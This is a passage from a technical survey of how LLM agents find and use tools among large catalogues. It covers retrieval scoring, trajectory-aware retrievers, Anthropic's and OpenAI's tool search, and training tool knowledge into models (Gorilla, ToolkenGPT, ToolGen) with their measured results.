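A retriever can also score well by luck, especially when the catalogue is small and the shortlist is long. Repantis, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The 99% Success Paradox*, a study from Meta, illustrate this with Anthropic's set-up of 58 tools, assuming that four of them are relevant to a task. If an application shows 20 tools chosen at random, the probability that at least one of the four is among them is

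P = 1 − C(*N* − *R*, *K*) / C(*N*, *K*),

where *N* is the number of tools, *R* the number that are relevant, *K* the number shown, and C(*n*, *k*) the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. This gives

1 − (38 × 37 × 36 × 35) / (58 × 57 × 56 × 55) ≈ 0.83.

A test that counts any relevant tool as a success would therefore give random selection a score of 83%. To correct for this, the researchers propose a measure called Bits-over-Random:

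log₂(observed success rate / success rate of random selection).

A score of zero bits means the retriever does no better than random selection, and each additional bit means it does twice as well. With 20 of the 58 tools shown, even a perfect retriever scores only 0.28 bits. With five shown, random selection succeeds 31% of the time and a perfect retriever scores 1.7 bits.

The result depends heavily on what counts as success. Picking 20 tools at random finds only 34% of the relevant ones on average. It finds all four only about 1% of the time, so a high score would mean a great deal on a task that needs all four.

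Random picks also succeed far less often in a large catalogue. If one tool out of Alibaba Cloud's 3,616 is correct, 15 random picks include it 0.4% of the time. The gateway's 98.2% is therefore 7.9 bits above chance, close to the maximum. BM25's 67.7% is 7.4 bits above chance, only half a bit less, although it misses the right tool for nearly a third of requests. Repantis and colleagues found the same pattern in document search, where two systems 13 percentage points apart in recall differed by 0.2 bits. The measure helps detect inflated scores in small catalogues but is a poor way to choose between retrievers for large ones.

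Their advice on shortlist length follows from the formula. Once a longer list stops finding more relevant tools, doubling it lowers the score by about one bit. They recommend adding no more tools when even a perfect retriever would score below 0.1 bits, which happens at 28 tools in the 58-tool example. For a quick estimate, a developer can calculate *KR*/*N*, the average number of relevant tools in a random list of *K*. When this reaches 3, random selection succeeds about 95% of the time.

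This gives an upper limit, but the best length also depends on how well the model chooses from the list. Li and colleagues measured both parts. Overall accuracy is recall at *k* multiplied by the share of requests for which the model picks the right tool when it is on the list:

| Tools shown | Recall | Correct choice when the tool is present | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86.4% | 87.6% | 75.7% |
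| 15 | 98.2% | 82.9% | 81.4% |
| 50 | 98.8% | 81.0% | 80.0% |

Alibaba Cloud retrieves 15 tools by default. Kong and colleagues noted in 2023 that retrieved tools tend to resemble one another, which can make choosing among them harder than choosing from a random list of the same length. Their system therefore also retrieves worked examples that show how similar APIs differ.

Showing the model a fixed number of tools wastes space on easy requests. In *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) trained a small program to read down the ranked list and decide for each request when to stop. The program was rewarded when the right tool was on the list, but less for longer lists, which are more likely to include it by chance. They tested it on 370 functions from a standard benchmark, some with names as similar as `calc_area_triangle` and `calculate_triangle_area`.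 The program's lists averaged 7.4 functions and included the right one for 90.3% of requests, compared with 90.8% for a fixed list of 50.

They then gave the lists to Claude Sonnet 4.6, using a version of the program that showed only 2.2 functions on average. When the right function was on the list, Claude chose it 93.1% of the time, compared with 87.1% for a fixed list of five. This comparison favors the short lists, which tended to include the right function only when the request was easy. Over all 120 requests, Claude was correct slightly more often with the fixed list, 73.3% of the time against 71.7%, a difference of two requests. The variable list saved tokens, but the test does not show that it made the agent more accurate.

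The approach also depends on a decent ranking. On another benchmark, BM25 ranked the right tool first only a third of the time, and the program learned to show about 81 of 100 tools.

### Tools that the opening request does not mention

The main objection to retrieval is that a single search on the opening request misses tools the request does not mention, such as those for the network and switch that Alibaba Cloud's load balancer needs. When Li and colleagues tested such requests on a collection of 3,616 tools, the first search found all the prerequisites only 24.5% of the time. Letting the model search again for missing tools raised this to 56.1%, but neither approach ever found the full set for tasks involving five or more tools.

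One solution uses the tools' schemas. For example, the tool that creates a switch requires a network identifier, which the tool that creates a network returns. Software follows these links in advance and stores the whole chain, so that the retriever can add all of a tool's prerequisites when it finds that tool. The system then found every prerequisite in every test, including chains of 12 tools. However, the test chains appear to come from the same schemas, which would make a perfect score almost inevitable. The method also works only if schemas record which tool produces which input, and many tasks branch in ways that no schema describes. For example, whether a shop assistant should refund or exchange an item depends on what the customer says and on the order record.

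Trajectory-aware methods deal with this by searching again at every step, taking earlier calls into account. ProTIP (2023) subtracts the embeddings of tools already chosen from the request's embedding, so that the remainder represents the unfinished part of the task. ToolNet suggests the tools that most often followed the previous call in past runs.

*TRACER* (Kher, DK and colleagues, 2026), a system built at Microsoft, uses a fuller record of past runs. It arranges the tool calls from successful runs in a tree. Each point in the tree stands for a sequence of calls, and its branches lead to the tools that agents called next. For example, when a new agent has looked up a customer and then an order, TRACER goes to the matching point and considers the tools on its branches.

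It scores each candidate *t* on two signals. *P*(*t*) is the logarithm of how often past agents took that branch. *L*(*t*) reflects how closely the current conversation resembles those in which they took it, measured by comparing embeddings. The final score is

*s*(*t*) = [(1 − *w*)*L*(*t*) + *wP*(*t*)] / *T*,

where a small trained model sets the weight *w* and the scaling factor *T* afresh at each step. If nobody has followed the current sequence before, or if the candidates' scores are too close together, TRACER falls back on an ordinary embedding search of the descriptions.

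In one test, a customer wanted a prepaid return label. At that point in the conversation, TRACER put the tool that starts a return in ninth place, so the model did not receive it and correctly chose `get_return_label`.

To test the retriever on its own, Kher and colleagues recorded the model's choice at each step but then continued from the correct call, so that one mistake could not affect the next step. They compared TRACER with an embedding search of tool descriptions that also used the whole conversation and ran again at every step. With five tools shown from a set of 21, GPT-5.4 chose correctly 88.3% of the time with TRACER and 72.7% with the description search. With ten shown from 46, Grok 4.20 chose correctly 70.8% of the time with TRACER and 35.8% with the description search. Searching again at every step therefore explains only part of TRACER's benefit, and its records of past use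 explain much of the rest. TRACER also did better than showing the model the full list of tools in most of their tests.

The exact order of past calls may matter less than the design suggests. On the largest set of tools, the trained model gave an average weight of 0.019 to how often agents had taken each branch and relied almost entirely on the similarity between conversations. In a test with Grok 4.20, a tree that recorded only the last two calls did slightly better than the full sequence, though the difference was within normal variation between runs.

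TRACER needs a log of successful runs, so it cannot help much with a new catalogue or a newly added tool. It also handles general-purpose tools badly. In a banking test, agents searched the knowledge base at so many different points that no tool sequence predicted the search, and adding three such general tools to every list raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 5.8 points. Mistakes also build up. When the agent continued from its own choices, its sequences fell outside the recorded ones about three times as often, and TRACER had to use the weaker description search.

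Changing the list at every step also gives up the discount from prompt caching. On the largest set, TRACER's prompts averaged 2,800 tokens per step, while prompts with all 128 tools averaged 14,200. But at a tenth of the normal price, 14,200 cached tokens cost about as much as 1,420 new ones, roughly half the price of TRACER's shorter prompt. Adding new definitions to the end of the conversation would keep the discount, but the earlier ones would stay in the prompt, so the list would grow with every step.

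## Letting the model search for tools as it works

TRACER and similar systems search again at every step, but software outside the model chooses what to search for. With tool search, the model makes that choice itself. Its prompt starts with a search tool and perhaps a few others. When the model needs another tool, it calls the search tool, and the matching definitions are added to the prompt. Developers call this deferred loading because each full definition stays out of the prompt until the model needs it.

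### The case for letting the model ask

Partway through a task, the model's prompt contains the user's request and the result of every tool call so far, so the model can describe what the next step needs even if the user never mentioned it. *MCP-Zero* (Fei, Zheng and Feng, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "Debug the file". The job requires tools for reading files, editing code and running commands, none of which the request names.

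Models may also write better search queries than users do. Users tend to describe problems, while tool definitions describe operations, and a model can phrase its query like a definition. If the results aren't useful, it can search again with different words.

MCP-Zero was an early attempt to build on this. The researchers instruct the model to write a short request whenever it lacks a tool, with one line for the kind of server and one for the operation. To debug a Python file, it might begin with:

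```
server: local file system
tool: read the contents of a file
```

Software compares the first line with descriptions of the available servers and keeps the closest. It then compares the second line with the tools on those servers. Each comparison gives a cosine similarity, *s* for the server and *t* for the tool, and the final score is

(*s* × *t*) × max(*s*, *t*).

The last factor favours a tool with one very close match over a tool with two moderate matches. Similarities of 0.8 and 0.6 score 0.384, while 0.7 and 0.7 score 0.343, although their products without this factor are almost the same. The model receives the best match and can ask again at any point.

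Fei and colleagues tested how the wording of a search query affects results on APIBank, a set of conversations that use 48 tools. Searching with the user's own words ranked the right tool first for 71.6% of single requests, compared with 95.2% to 96.6% when one of three models wrote the query. In longer conversations, the figure rose from 65.1% to between 90.3% and 94.6%. The collection is tiny, but the gap is large and the comparison is directly relevant to the argument.

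The comparison with listing all 48 definitions is less one-sided:

| Model | Full list | MCP-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.2% | 95.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.7% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.2% | 96.6% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model that gained much from MCP-Zero, because it was the only one that had trouble with the list. When the researchers instead gave it a short list of tools from the right field, it chose correctly in every longer conversation, compared with 91.4% of them with MCP-Zero. For all three models, MCP-Zero cut the tool text from about 6,300 tokens to 111.

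### A request through Anthropic's tool search

Anthropic added tool search to its service in November 2025. A developer defers a tool by adding `"defer_loading": true` to its definition. Anthropic's guide, *Tool search tool*, gives an example with two deferred tools, `get_weather` and `search_files`, and a user who asks about the weather in San Francisco.

The application sends both definitions in full, but Anthropic's server leaves them out of the prompt, which contains only the search tool. Claude then writes a search:

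```json
{ "name": "tool_search_tool_regex", "input": { "pattern": "weather" } }
```

The server searches the names, descriptions and arguments of the deferred tools for the pattern, and returns a reference to `get_weather`. It expands the reference into the full definition, and Claude calls the tool with San Francisco as the location. The definition of `search_files` never enters the prompt. The new definition goes into the conversation at the point of the search, so everything before it stays in the cache.

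In this example, Claude searches with a regular expression, which is a pattern for matching text. The expression `get_.*_data` matches both `get_user_data` and `get_weather_data`. Developers can instead choose a BM25 search, in which Claude writes ordinary words. Both match wording rather than meaning, so developers who want to use embeddings can write their own search tool. Anthropic's server will expand the references that tool returns in the same way.

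In June 2026, Anthropic's documentation described search patterns as case-sensitive, so a search for "slack" could miss "Slack", and each search returned three to five tools. Searches now ignore case, and Claude can ask for more than the default maximum of five tools. Tool search is also now on by default in the Claude Agent SDK, a code library for building agents, according to the documentation.

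A request can still include at most 10,000 deferred tools. That is enough for PayPal's catalogue, but an application using Alibaba Cloud's 23,284 operations would first have to select some of them.

### A request through OpenAI's tool search

OpenAI followed with its own version of tool search in GPT-5.4, which The Next Web (2026) reported on 5 March. It groups functions into namespaces, and the model at first sees only each namespace's name and description. MCP servers serve as ready-made namespaces.

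In the example from OpenAI's guide, a group called `crm` has the description "CRM tools for customer lookup and order management" and contains a deferred function, `list_open_orders`. The user asks for the open orders of customer CUST-12345. GPT-6.2 Astra responds by naming the group:

```json
{ "type": "tool_search_call", "arguments": { "paths": ["crm"] } }
```

OpenAI's server adds the definition of `list_open_orders` to the end of the prompt, and the model calls it with the customer's number. Because the model picked a group from a short list instead of writing search terms, a poorly worded function description cannot stop it from finding the function, although a poor description of the group could.

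OpenAI recommends putting fewer than ten functions in each group, to save tokens and improve the model's performance. Developers can also defer functions individually, but this keeps only the argument schemas out of the prompt. The model still sees every name and description. OpenAI prefers groups and MCP servers for that reason, and because it has mainly trained its models to search those.

The menu grows with the catalogue. If each entry takes 25 tokens, a menu of 10,000 tools in groups of ten takes 25,000 tokens. A menu with one entry for each of the 110,482 MCP projects from which Tang and colleagues extracted tools would take about 2.8 million. For very large catalogues, OpenAI offers a second mode, in which the model writes a goal such as "Find the shipping ETA tool for order_42" and the application runs its own search. The application can return tools that were not listed in the original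 request, so the catalogue has no fixed limit. OpenAI advises developers to check the definitions of tools returned this way carefully and expose only trusted ones.

Other developers have adopted the idea. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven programming assistants, traces deferred loading to Claude Code. In April the study listed it as a feature of Claude Code alone, but by July it had found independent versions elsewhere. OpenAI's Codex defers MCP tools by default and searches them with BM25. Hermes switches to search only when the definitions of its MCP and plugin tools would fill more than 10% of the context window.

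### What the two companies measured

Anthropic reported that tool search cut token use by 85%. In its example, the prompt of an agent with more than 50 MCP tools started at about 77,000 tokens, 72,000 of them tool definitions. With tool search, the total was about 8,700 tokens, including the definitions of the three to five tools Claude found. In internal tests with large tool libraries, accuracy rose from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Claude Opus 4.5.

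OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reported a smaller reduction in token use. OpenAI ran 250 tasks from MCP-Atlas, a public benchmark of multi-step work, with all 36 of the benchmark's MCP servers connected. Putting the servers behind tool search reduced token use by 47%, and accuracy stayed the same.

Anthropic and OpenAI measured the savings differently. Anthropic's example counts the prompt before the main work begins, when tool definitions make up most of it. OpenAI counted every token over whole tasks, including tool results and the model's own writing, which tool search does not shorten.

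Accuracy gains differed between models, probably because tool search can only recover accuracy lost to the long list. Opus 4 gained 25 points, the stronger Opus 4.5 gained 8.6, and GPT-5.4 gained none. Stacklok, which offers a free rival search tool, found a similar pattern when it tested its own product on three models. The share of correct choices rose from 38% to 69.4% for gpt-oss-20B, a small open model, and from 83.2% to 92.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but fell from 94.6% to 93.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. A model that already chooses well from the full list has little to gain from a search, and its accuracy can fall when the search misses the right tool.

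The tests also differed. Anthropic has published neither its tasks nor the number of tools, but Opus 4's 49% suggests that the tasks were hard or the tools easy to confuse. OpenAI scored complete tasks, and GPT-5.4 fails about a third of those on MCP-Atlas, many of them probably for reasons unrelated to the choice of tool. Those other errors could hide a modest improvement in choosing tools. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, a guide for developers, states that tool search improves tool selection "in real deployments", but it gives no figures. Outsiders would have to run both systems on the same tasks to tell these explanations apart.

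Using fewer tokens does not always lower the bill much. In the earlier task of eleven requests on Claude Fable 5.2, tool search would cut the cost of definitions from 66 cents with caching to about 4 cents, because the application would no longer pay to put 55,000 tokens in the cache. But when many tasks share a cached list, they already split that expense, so tool search saves less. *CacheRouter* (2026) compares the two approaches on 30 short questions. Adding tools on request used less than half as many input tokens as sending the full list, but the calculated charge was only about 12% lower, because 96% of the full list's tokens came from the cache. The searching agent answered all 30 questions, and the agent with the full list missed one.

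Each search also adds a delay, because it requires another round trip to the model. *Progressive Disclosure of Agent Skills* (2026) measured this delay for skills, which are packages of written instructions that an agent can load like tools. With a library of 50 skills, the small model Qwen3-8B took 2.01 seconds when it loaded skills on demand and 1.75 seconds when they were all in the prompt. Larger libraries should favour loading on demand, because a longer prompt also takes the model more time to read.

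### Tools the model never looks for

A model will search for a tool only if it has some indication that the tool exists. Suppose a user asks whether a colleague is free on Friday, and the calendar tool is deferred. The model may search for it, or it may reply that it has no access to calendars. A retriever that runs on every request avoids this failure because it doesn't depend on the model to start the search.

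Both companies address this by telling the model roughly what tools are available. OpenAI's groups do this automatically. Anthropic suggests adding a sentence to the instructions, such as "You can search for tools to interact with Slack, GitHub, and Jira", and its Agent SDK now gives the agent a summary of the available tools.

The companies disagree about whether to keep some tools loaded. Anthropic recommends loading the three to five most used tools from the start, so that common tasks need no search. OpenAI's guide to its Agents API generally advises against mixing loaded and deferred functions in one session. Neither company gives figures to support its advice. One risk of mixing is that a model will use a loaded tool when a search would have found a better one.

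Models seem to search very little when they can see suitable tools. *GatewayBench* (2026) examined AgentCore, a gateway that offers a search tool alongside its full list of tools. In 1,800 runs with each model, agents used the search tool 11 times with GPT-5.1 and 19 times with GPT-5.4. That was sensible because every tool they needed was already in the prompt, but it doesn't show that they would search if some were missing.

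Stronger models search for tools fairly well when they have to. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) gives agents a catalogue of 511 tools that they can reach only through a simple keyword search. The three strongest models found 87% to 88% of the tools in the reference solutions, and a weaker one, GLM 4.6V, found 70%. Some of the misses may be harmless, since an agent can solve a task with other tools.

An agent can also lose tools during a long task. When the conversation outgrows the context window, the Agent SDK shortens the older messages and removes the tool definitions that the agent's searches had added to them. The agent then has to search again.

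### Tools hidden by their descriptions

A search can also fail because the tool's definition lacks the words in the query. Anthropic contrasts a tool named `query_db_orders`, described as "Execute order query", with one named `search_customer_orders`, whose description mentions customers, dates, status, shipping and payment. A search for "shipping" finds only the second.

A search by wording alone finds nothing for the Slack request that Saha and colleagues tested at PayPal. The model can then try "message", which a one-time retriever cannot do. But Anthropic's search returns an empty list when nothing matches, so the model has to work out whether the tool is missing or the search term was wrong. If the search returns five unsuitable tools instead, the model may use one of them. Even if it rejects them, their definitions stay in the prompt. *Explore Separately, Adopt Selectively* (2026) identifies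 these leftovers from failed attempts as a problem that search methods have not yet solved.

### Searching thousands of tools

The first outside tests of Anthropic's search came from companies with products to promote. *We Threw 4,000 Tools at Anthropic's New Tool Search* (Gustin, 2025) loaded 4,027 tools from Arcade, a company that supplies tools for agents, and ran 25 simple tasks such as sending an email to a colleague. According to Stacklok's summary, the search found the right tool 56% of the time with patterns and 64% with BM25. That is a difference of two tasks, 14 against 16, and 25 tasks are too few to rank the two methods.

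A December 2025 test by Stacklok compared its own product, which combines BM25 with embeddings, with Anthropic's search on 2,792 tools. A language model wrote one request for each tool, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then had to find and choose that tool. With Anthropic's search, the right tool appeared in the results 48% of the time, and Claude chose it 34% of the time. With Stacklok's product, the figures were 98% and 94%.

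Stacklok had an interest in the outcome, and its method has a weakness because it counts choosing an equivalent tool from another server as an error. But that rule applied to both products, and researchers without a rival product have found similar gaps between matching words and matching meaning. For *HumanMCP*, Laddha, Changbencharoen and colleagues (2026) wrote requests for tools in the MCP-Zero collection in the style of five kinds of user, from novices to experts. The table compares their results with Stacklok's and those of Li and colleagues at Alibaba Cloud.

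| Test | Tools | Results per search | Found by matching words | Found with embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacklok | 2,792 | about 5 | 48% | 98% (with BM25) |
| Laddha and colleagues | 2,000 | 10 | 61% | 88% |
| Li and colleagues | 3,616 | 15 | 68% | 98% (with BM25) |

The catalogues and requests differ, so the rows are not directly comparable. But searches that matched only words missed the right tool 32% to 52% of the time, and embeddings avoided most of those misses in each test. Laddha and colleagues also found that a poor search can be worse than none. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model, chose the right tool 65% of the time when given all 2,000 definitions, 59% when given BM25's top ten, and 76% when given the top ten from an embedding search.

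The tests in the table's last two rows are harsher than real use in one respect, because they ran a single search on each request, worded as a user might word it, with no model to rephrase it or try again. Anthropic has also improved its search since Stacklok and Arcade tested it. A developer with thousands of tools would still do well to supply an embedding search, which both companies' services allow.

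Better matching does not solve the whole problem. In *SING*, Shi, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested MCP-Zero, which uses embeddings, on 7,471 tools from 779 MCP servers. They were comparing it with their own system, SING, so they had no incentive to make it look good. Their agent, which ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, passed 65.2% of MCP-Atlas tasks when they gave it the right servers. It passed 45.4% when it had to find tools with MCP-Zero among the benchmark's own servers, and 34.0% when it had to search the full collection.

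They then had a language model read each failed run and identify the earliest cause. It attributed 84 of 273 failures in the smaller collection and 156 of 329 in the full collection to the search, meaning that the agent had asked for the right thing but the search had returned no tool that could do it. A more capable model or more careful prompting would not necessarily have helped in those cases.

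Before any request arrives, SING has a language model invent realistic tasks for each tool and extract short goals from them. The search then compares the agent's request with these goals as well as with the developer's description, so it can still find a badly described tool. It also follows links between tools that are commonly used together. On the full collection, SING reduced search failures from 156 to 91 and raised the pass rate from 34.0% to 40.2%. That is still 25 percentage points below the pass rate when the right servers are supplied.

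## Training knowledge of tools into the model

Developers can train a model on its tools in advance, so that it writes the right call from memory. Such a model would not have to search for tools, so a poor search could not make it fail. The tool definitions also take up no room in the prompt, and the model should be less likely to invent a tool that does not exist.

Toolformer trained a language model to use five tools in 2023. Researchers have since tried the same with thousands of tools, and the results depend heavily on whether the test uses tools the model saw in training.

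### How Gorilla learned 1,645 APIs

Patil and colleagues converted the documentation of their 1,645 API calls into records with the same fields, including each machine-learning model's purpose and reported performance, the call that loads it, and the call's arguments.

The researchers had no collection of real requests for these APIs, so they used GPT-4 to write some. For each API, GPT-4 received the documentation and three sample requests, then wrote ten new requests that the API could satisfy but that didn't mention its name. The researchers wrote only 18 examples by hand, six for each of the three libraries.

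They then trained LLaMA-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, to answer each request with a line of code such as this:

```python
torch.hub.load('pytorch/vision', 'densenet121', pretrained=True)
```

Gorilla was trained in two versions. One received only the requests, while the other also received the correct API's documentation after each request, with an instruction to use it for reference.

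The researchers scored the answers by comparing syntax trees, which represent a line of code as a function with its arguments branching off it. For the line above, the scoring software checks that the function is `torch.hub.load`, the source is `pytorch/vision` and the model is `densenet121`. It ignores `pretrained=True`, because that argument is optional.

A call is correct if its tree matches the API for which GPT-4 wrote the request. If the tree matches a different API in the collection, the call counts as an error. If it matches none of them, the call counts as a hallucination, or invented call. This definition is narrow because it misses made-up values in arguments that the software ignores.

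The table shows how often each model wrote the correct call. Where a retriever supplied documentation, the model received only the single closest match.

| Model | Documentation in the prompt | Torch Hub | HuggingFace | TensorFlow Hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorilla, trained on requests alone | none | 59% | 72% | 84% |
| Gorilla, trained on requests alone | BM25's choice | 38% | 11% | 34% |
| Gorilla, trained with documentation | none | 0% | 0% | 0% |
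| Gorilla, trained with documentation | BM25's choice | 40% | 17% | 42% |
| Gorilla, trained with documentation | OpenAI retriever's choice | 62% | 47% | 65% |
| Gorilla, trained with documentation | the correct entry | 67% | 91% | 94% |
| GPT-4 | none | 39% | 20% | 18% |
| GPT-3.5 | none | 48% | 17% | 42% |
| GPT-3.5 | the correct entry | 66% | 90% | 95% |

Without documentation, Gorilla beat much larger models and invented far fewer calls. Depending on the library, it invented 5% to 11% of its calls, compared with 37% to 79% for GPT-4.

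### What Gorilla's scores measure

The comparison favours Gorilla because the researchers divided the request–API pairs, not the APIs, between training and testing. The Torch Hub percentages are consistent with a test of 186 requests, about a fifth of those written for that library. If each API had ten requests and a random fifth of all the requests went into the test, the chance that all ten requests for a given API ended up there would be about one in ten million. Gorilla had therefore seen practically every test API in training, as the answer to other requests. Its scores of 59%, 72% and 84% measure how well it recalled familiar APIs, not how it would handle new ones.

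A further problem is that Gorilla's HuggingFace scores are not directly comparable with those of the other systems. The collection covered only a small fraction of the models on HuggingFace, so the other systems could easily name a real model that the software would count as invented. To allow for this, the researchers gave those systems credit for naming the right kind of task, which was a looser standard than Gorilla had to meet.

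Adding a retriever often made Gorilla worse. On HuggingFace, BM25 retrieval lowered the accuracy of the version trained on requests alone from 72% to 11%. A wrong documentation entry can mislead the model, but even the correct one lowered accuracy from 72% to 46%, probably because the model had never seen a request with documentation attached. The version trained with documentation did much better when given the correct entry. But it had learned to read documentation without learning the APIs, so without an entry it got no calls right and made up nearly all of them.

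GPT-3.5, with no special training, did about as well as this version when both received the correct entry. The looser scoring helped GPT-3.5 on HuggingFace, but on the other two libraries, where the test was the same for both models, their scores were within about a point of each other. Gorilla's training therefore helped mainly when the model had to work from memory.

The researchers also tested whether models could meet a requirement in a request, such as an image classifier with at least 80% accuracy on a standard test. Without documentation, Gorilla met the requirement 47.9% of the time, compared with 43.7% for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These percentages fit a test of 142 requests, so Gorilla's lead would be six requests. With the correct documentation entry, GPT-3.5 was slightly ahead of Gorilla, at 69.0% to 67.6%.

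Patil and colleagues also claim that Gorilla adapts when documentation changes. They illustrate this with a request to remove the background from an image. When they changed the model named in the documentation from `fcn_resnet50` to `fcn_resnet101`, Gorilla changed its call to match. It did the same when they changed the source from `pytorch/vision` to an NVIDIA collection. These two examples show that Gorilla can follow an edited entry, but they did not measure how often it does.

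### A token for each tool

Gorilla spells out each call as ordinary text, so it can misspell a name or combine parts of two APIs. Hao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ToolkenGPT*, gave each tool a token of its own instead. To choose the next token, a language model computes a list of numbers *h* from the text so far and multiplies it by a matrix *W* that has one row for each token in its vocabulary. ToolkenGPT adds a row for each tool:

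P(next token) = softmax([*W*_words ; *W*_tools] · *h*),

where softmax is a function that turns scores into probabilities. The model can now choose a tool exactly as it chooses a word. Training adjusts only the new rows and leaves the rest of the model alone.

Suppose the model is calculating the area of a square room with sides of 16 feet. After "the area is", the most probable token is the one for the tool `square`. The software then pauses the answer and shows the model a few examples of how to use that tool. The model writes 16, the tool returns 256, and the answer continues with 256. For training, the researchers took sentences such as "the area is 256 square feet" and replaced the number with the tool's token.

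Training the rows for 13 arithmetic tools took two minutes on one consumer graphics card. LoRA, a common method that trains small extra matrices inside the model, took 40 minutes on eight data-centre cards. The model trained with LoRA answered 62% of the one-step questions correctly, compared with 55% for the model with trained rows.

ToolkenGPT also handled up to 234 tools for looking up facts in a database, but each tool needed its own training examples, which a developer adding a tool would have to collect or generate. For 30 tools, accuracy was 56% with 10 real examples per tool and 95% with 40. When ChatGPT instead wrote the 40 examples from descriptions of the tools, accuracy was only 52%.

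In *ToolGen*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to the 46,985 APIs in ToolBench, the collection behind ToolLLM. They added a token for each API to Llama 3 8B, whose original vocabulary had 128,256 tokens. They first trained the model to produce the right token from a tool's documentation, then from a user's request, and finally in complete tasks with several calls. When the finished model names a tool, software fetches that tool's documentation so that the model can fill in the arguments. The prompt therefore contains documentation only for tools the model has already chosen.

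This design can prevent the model from naming tools that do not exist, because the software can block every token that does not stand for a tool when the model is about to name one. Without the block, 7% of ToolGen's choices were not real tools. Wang and colleagues also tested a Llama 3 version of ToolLLaMA that they had trained to use tools listed in its prompt. Without the list, more than half of the tool names it generated did not exist.

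ToolGen also ranked tools better than ToolLLM's retriever when searching the whole collection. Its advantage in completing tasks was much smaller, with a success rate of 53.3% compared with 51.6% for the Llama 3 version of ToolLLaMA with the retriever.

### The costs of memorising tools

The training damaged the model's other abilities. On six general tests, Llama 3's average score fell from 63.8% to 26.9%, and on school mathematics problems it fell from 49.3% to 1.7%. When Wang and colleagues mixed an equal amount of ordinary instruction data into the training, the average rose to 67.4%, still below the 71.7% of Meta's instruction-tuned version. The mixed training also raised task completion to 58.8%.

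Wang and colleagues acknowledge that ToolGen cannot use a completely new tool. It can handle small changes to an existing tool's arguments because it reads the current documentation after choosing the tool.

The vocabulary also grows with the catalogue, a problem that *Toolscaler*, by Su, Zhang and colleagues, and *ToolWeaver* (2026) both try to solve. Llama 3 8B represents each token with 4,096 numbers, so one token for each of the 1.3 million published MCP tools would add more than 5 billion numbers to a model that has 8 billion. ToolWeaver instead represents each tool with a short sequence of shared tokens. The choice of sequence matters. When Wang and colleagues gave each tool an arbitrary number spelled out in digits, the model completed 35.5% of tasks, compared with 55.0% when each tool had its own token.

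A model can also learn which token goes with a request without learning much about the tool. In *ToolSense*, a study at the software company SAP, Hathidara, Sistla and colleagues (2026) used ToolGen's first two training stages to teach Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, about 47,000 ToolBench APIs. The trained model's 50 best guesses included a suitable tool for 95.7% of the benchmark's requests, which are long and detailed like those in the training data. For shorter requests worded more like a real user's, the figure was 43.8%, compared with 55.6% for an ordinary embedding search.

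They then gave the model a tool's token and asked questions about what the tool does. After the first training stage, it answered 55.4% of multiple-choice questions correctly. After it learned to match requests to tokens, it answered only 31.4% correctly, where guessing would give 25%, and 50.0% of yes-or-no questions, the same as guessing. Learning to match requests to tokens had therefore erased much of what it knew. Training on shorter requests raised the share of short requests for which it found a tool to 87.8%, but lowered its multiple-choice score further, to 26.0%.

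Qwen3.5-4B, another small model, did not show this loss. After training with more varied exercises, it answered 72.8% of the multiple-choice questions correctly and found a suitable tool for 57.0% of the realistic requests, slightly more than the embedding search did. Hathidara and colleagues point out that the models' earlier training data may have included documentation for the same public APIs, which would not be the case for a company's private tools.

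Yu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *ParaTool*, avoid squeezing all the tools into one set of weights. They train a small set of additional weights Δθ for each tool. For each step of a task, a separate network decides how relevant each candidate tool is, and the software adds

Σ *α*ᵢ Δθᵢ

to the model's normal weights, where *α*ᵢ is the relevance of tool *i*. The model then writes the call without any documentation in its prompt.

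On a stable version of ToolBench with 2,098 tools, this method raised the share of completed tasks by 9.7% relative to strong methods that put documentation in the prompt. It also cut computation by up to 92%. But GPT-4o had to generate about 75 training examples per tool. At that rate, the published MCP tools would need about 100 million examples, and a changed tool would probably need new ones. The method makes most sense for a stable set of heavily used tools.

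### Editing what a model remembers

Models that have memorised an API will keep calling it after its developers replace it. For example, the machine-learning library PyTorch has replaced `torch.svd()` with `torch.linalg.svd()`, but a model that learned from older code may still write the old name. Retraining the model for every change would be expensive. Model editing is meant to change one piece of knowledge by adjusting a few weights, while leaving everything else as it was.

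In *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried ten editing methods on three code-writing models with 1.3 to 3 billion parameters. They gathered unfinished code that should be completed with one of 82 replacement functions, and kept the cases in which a model consistently wrote the outdated function instead. After each edit, they checked whether the model used the new function in that code and in other code that needed it, and whether it still completed unrelated code with the same functions as before.

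AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA that makes larger changes to the more important parts of the model, taught the new function best, but it also changed about half of the unrelated completions. The researchers therefore developed a restricted version that edits only the layers important for the API in question and leaves alone those important for all APIs.

| Model | Editing method | New function in the same code | New function in other code | Unrelated code unchanged |
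|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | AdaLoRA | 98.1% | 71.4% | 49.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | Restricted version | 98.2% | 74.3% | 88.1% |
| CodeGemma | AdaLoRA | 99.0% | 74.2% | 51.2% |
| CodeGemma | Restricted version | 99.2% | 84.3% | 85.8% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | AdaLoRA | 98.3% | 58.0% | 55.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | Restricted version | 98.4% | 75.3% | 80.0% |

The restricted version takes about four seconds per edit. It still changed 12% to 20% of the unrelated completions, although 14% of DeepSeek-Coder's completions differed even without an edit.

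Lin and colleagues also compared editing with a much simpler method, in which software scans the model's output for outdated function names, replaces them from a list and has the model finish the line. This gave the right name at least 96% of the time, including in code not used for the edit, where editing gave the right name 74% to 84% of the time. Editing was better at reproducing the whole line, including the arguments. In the code used for the edit, the restricted version of editing matched the original line exactly 64% to 92% of the time, while replacing the name did so 13% to 23% of the time.

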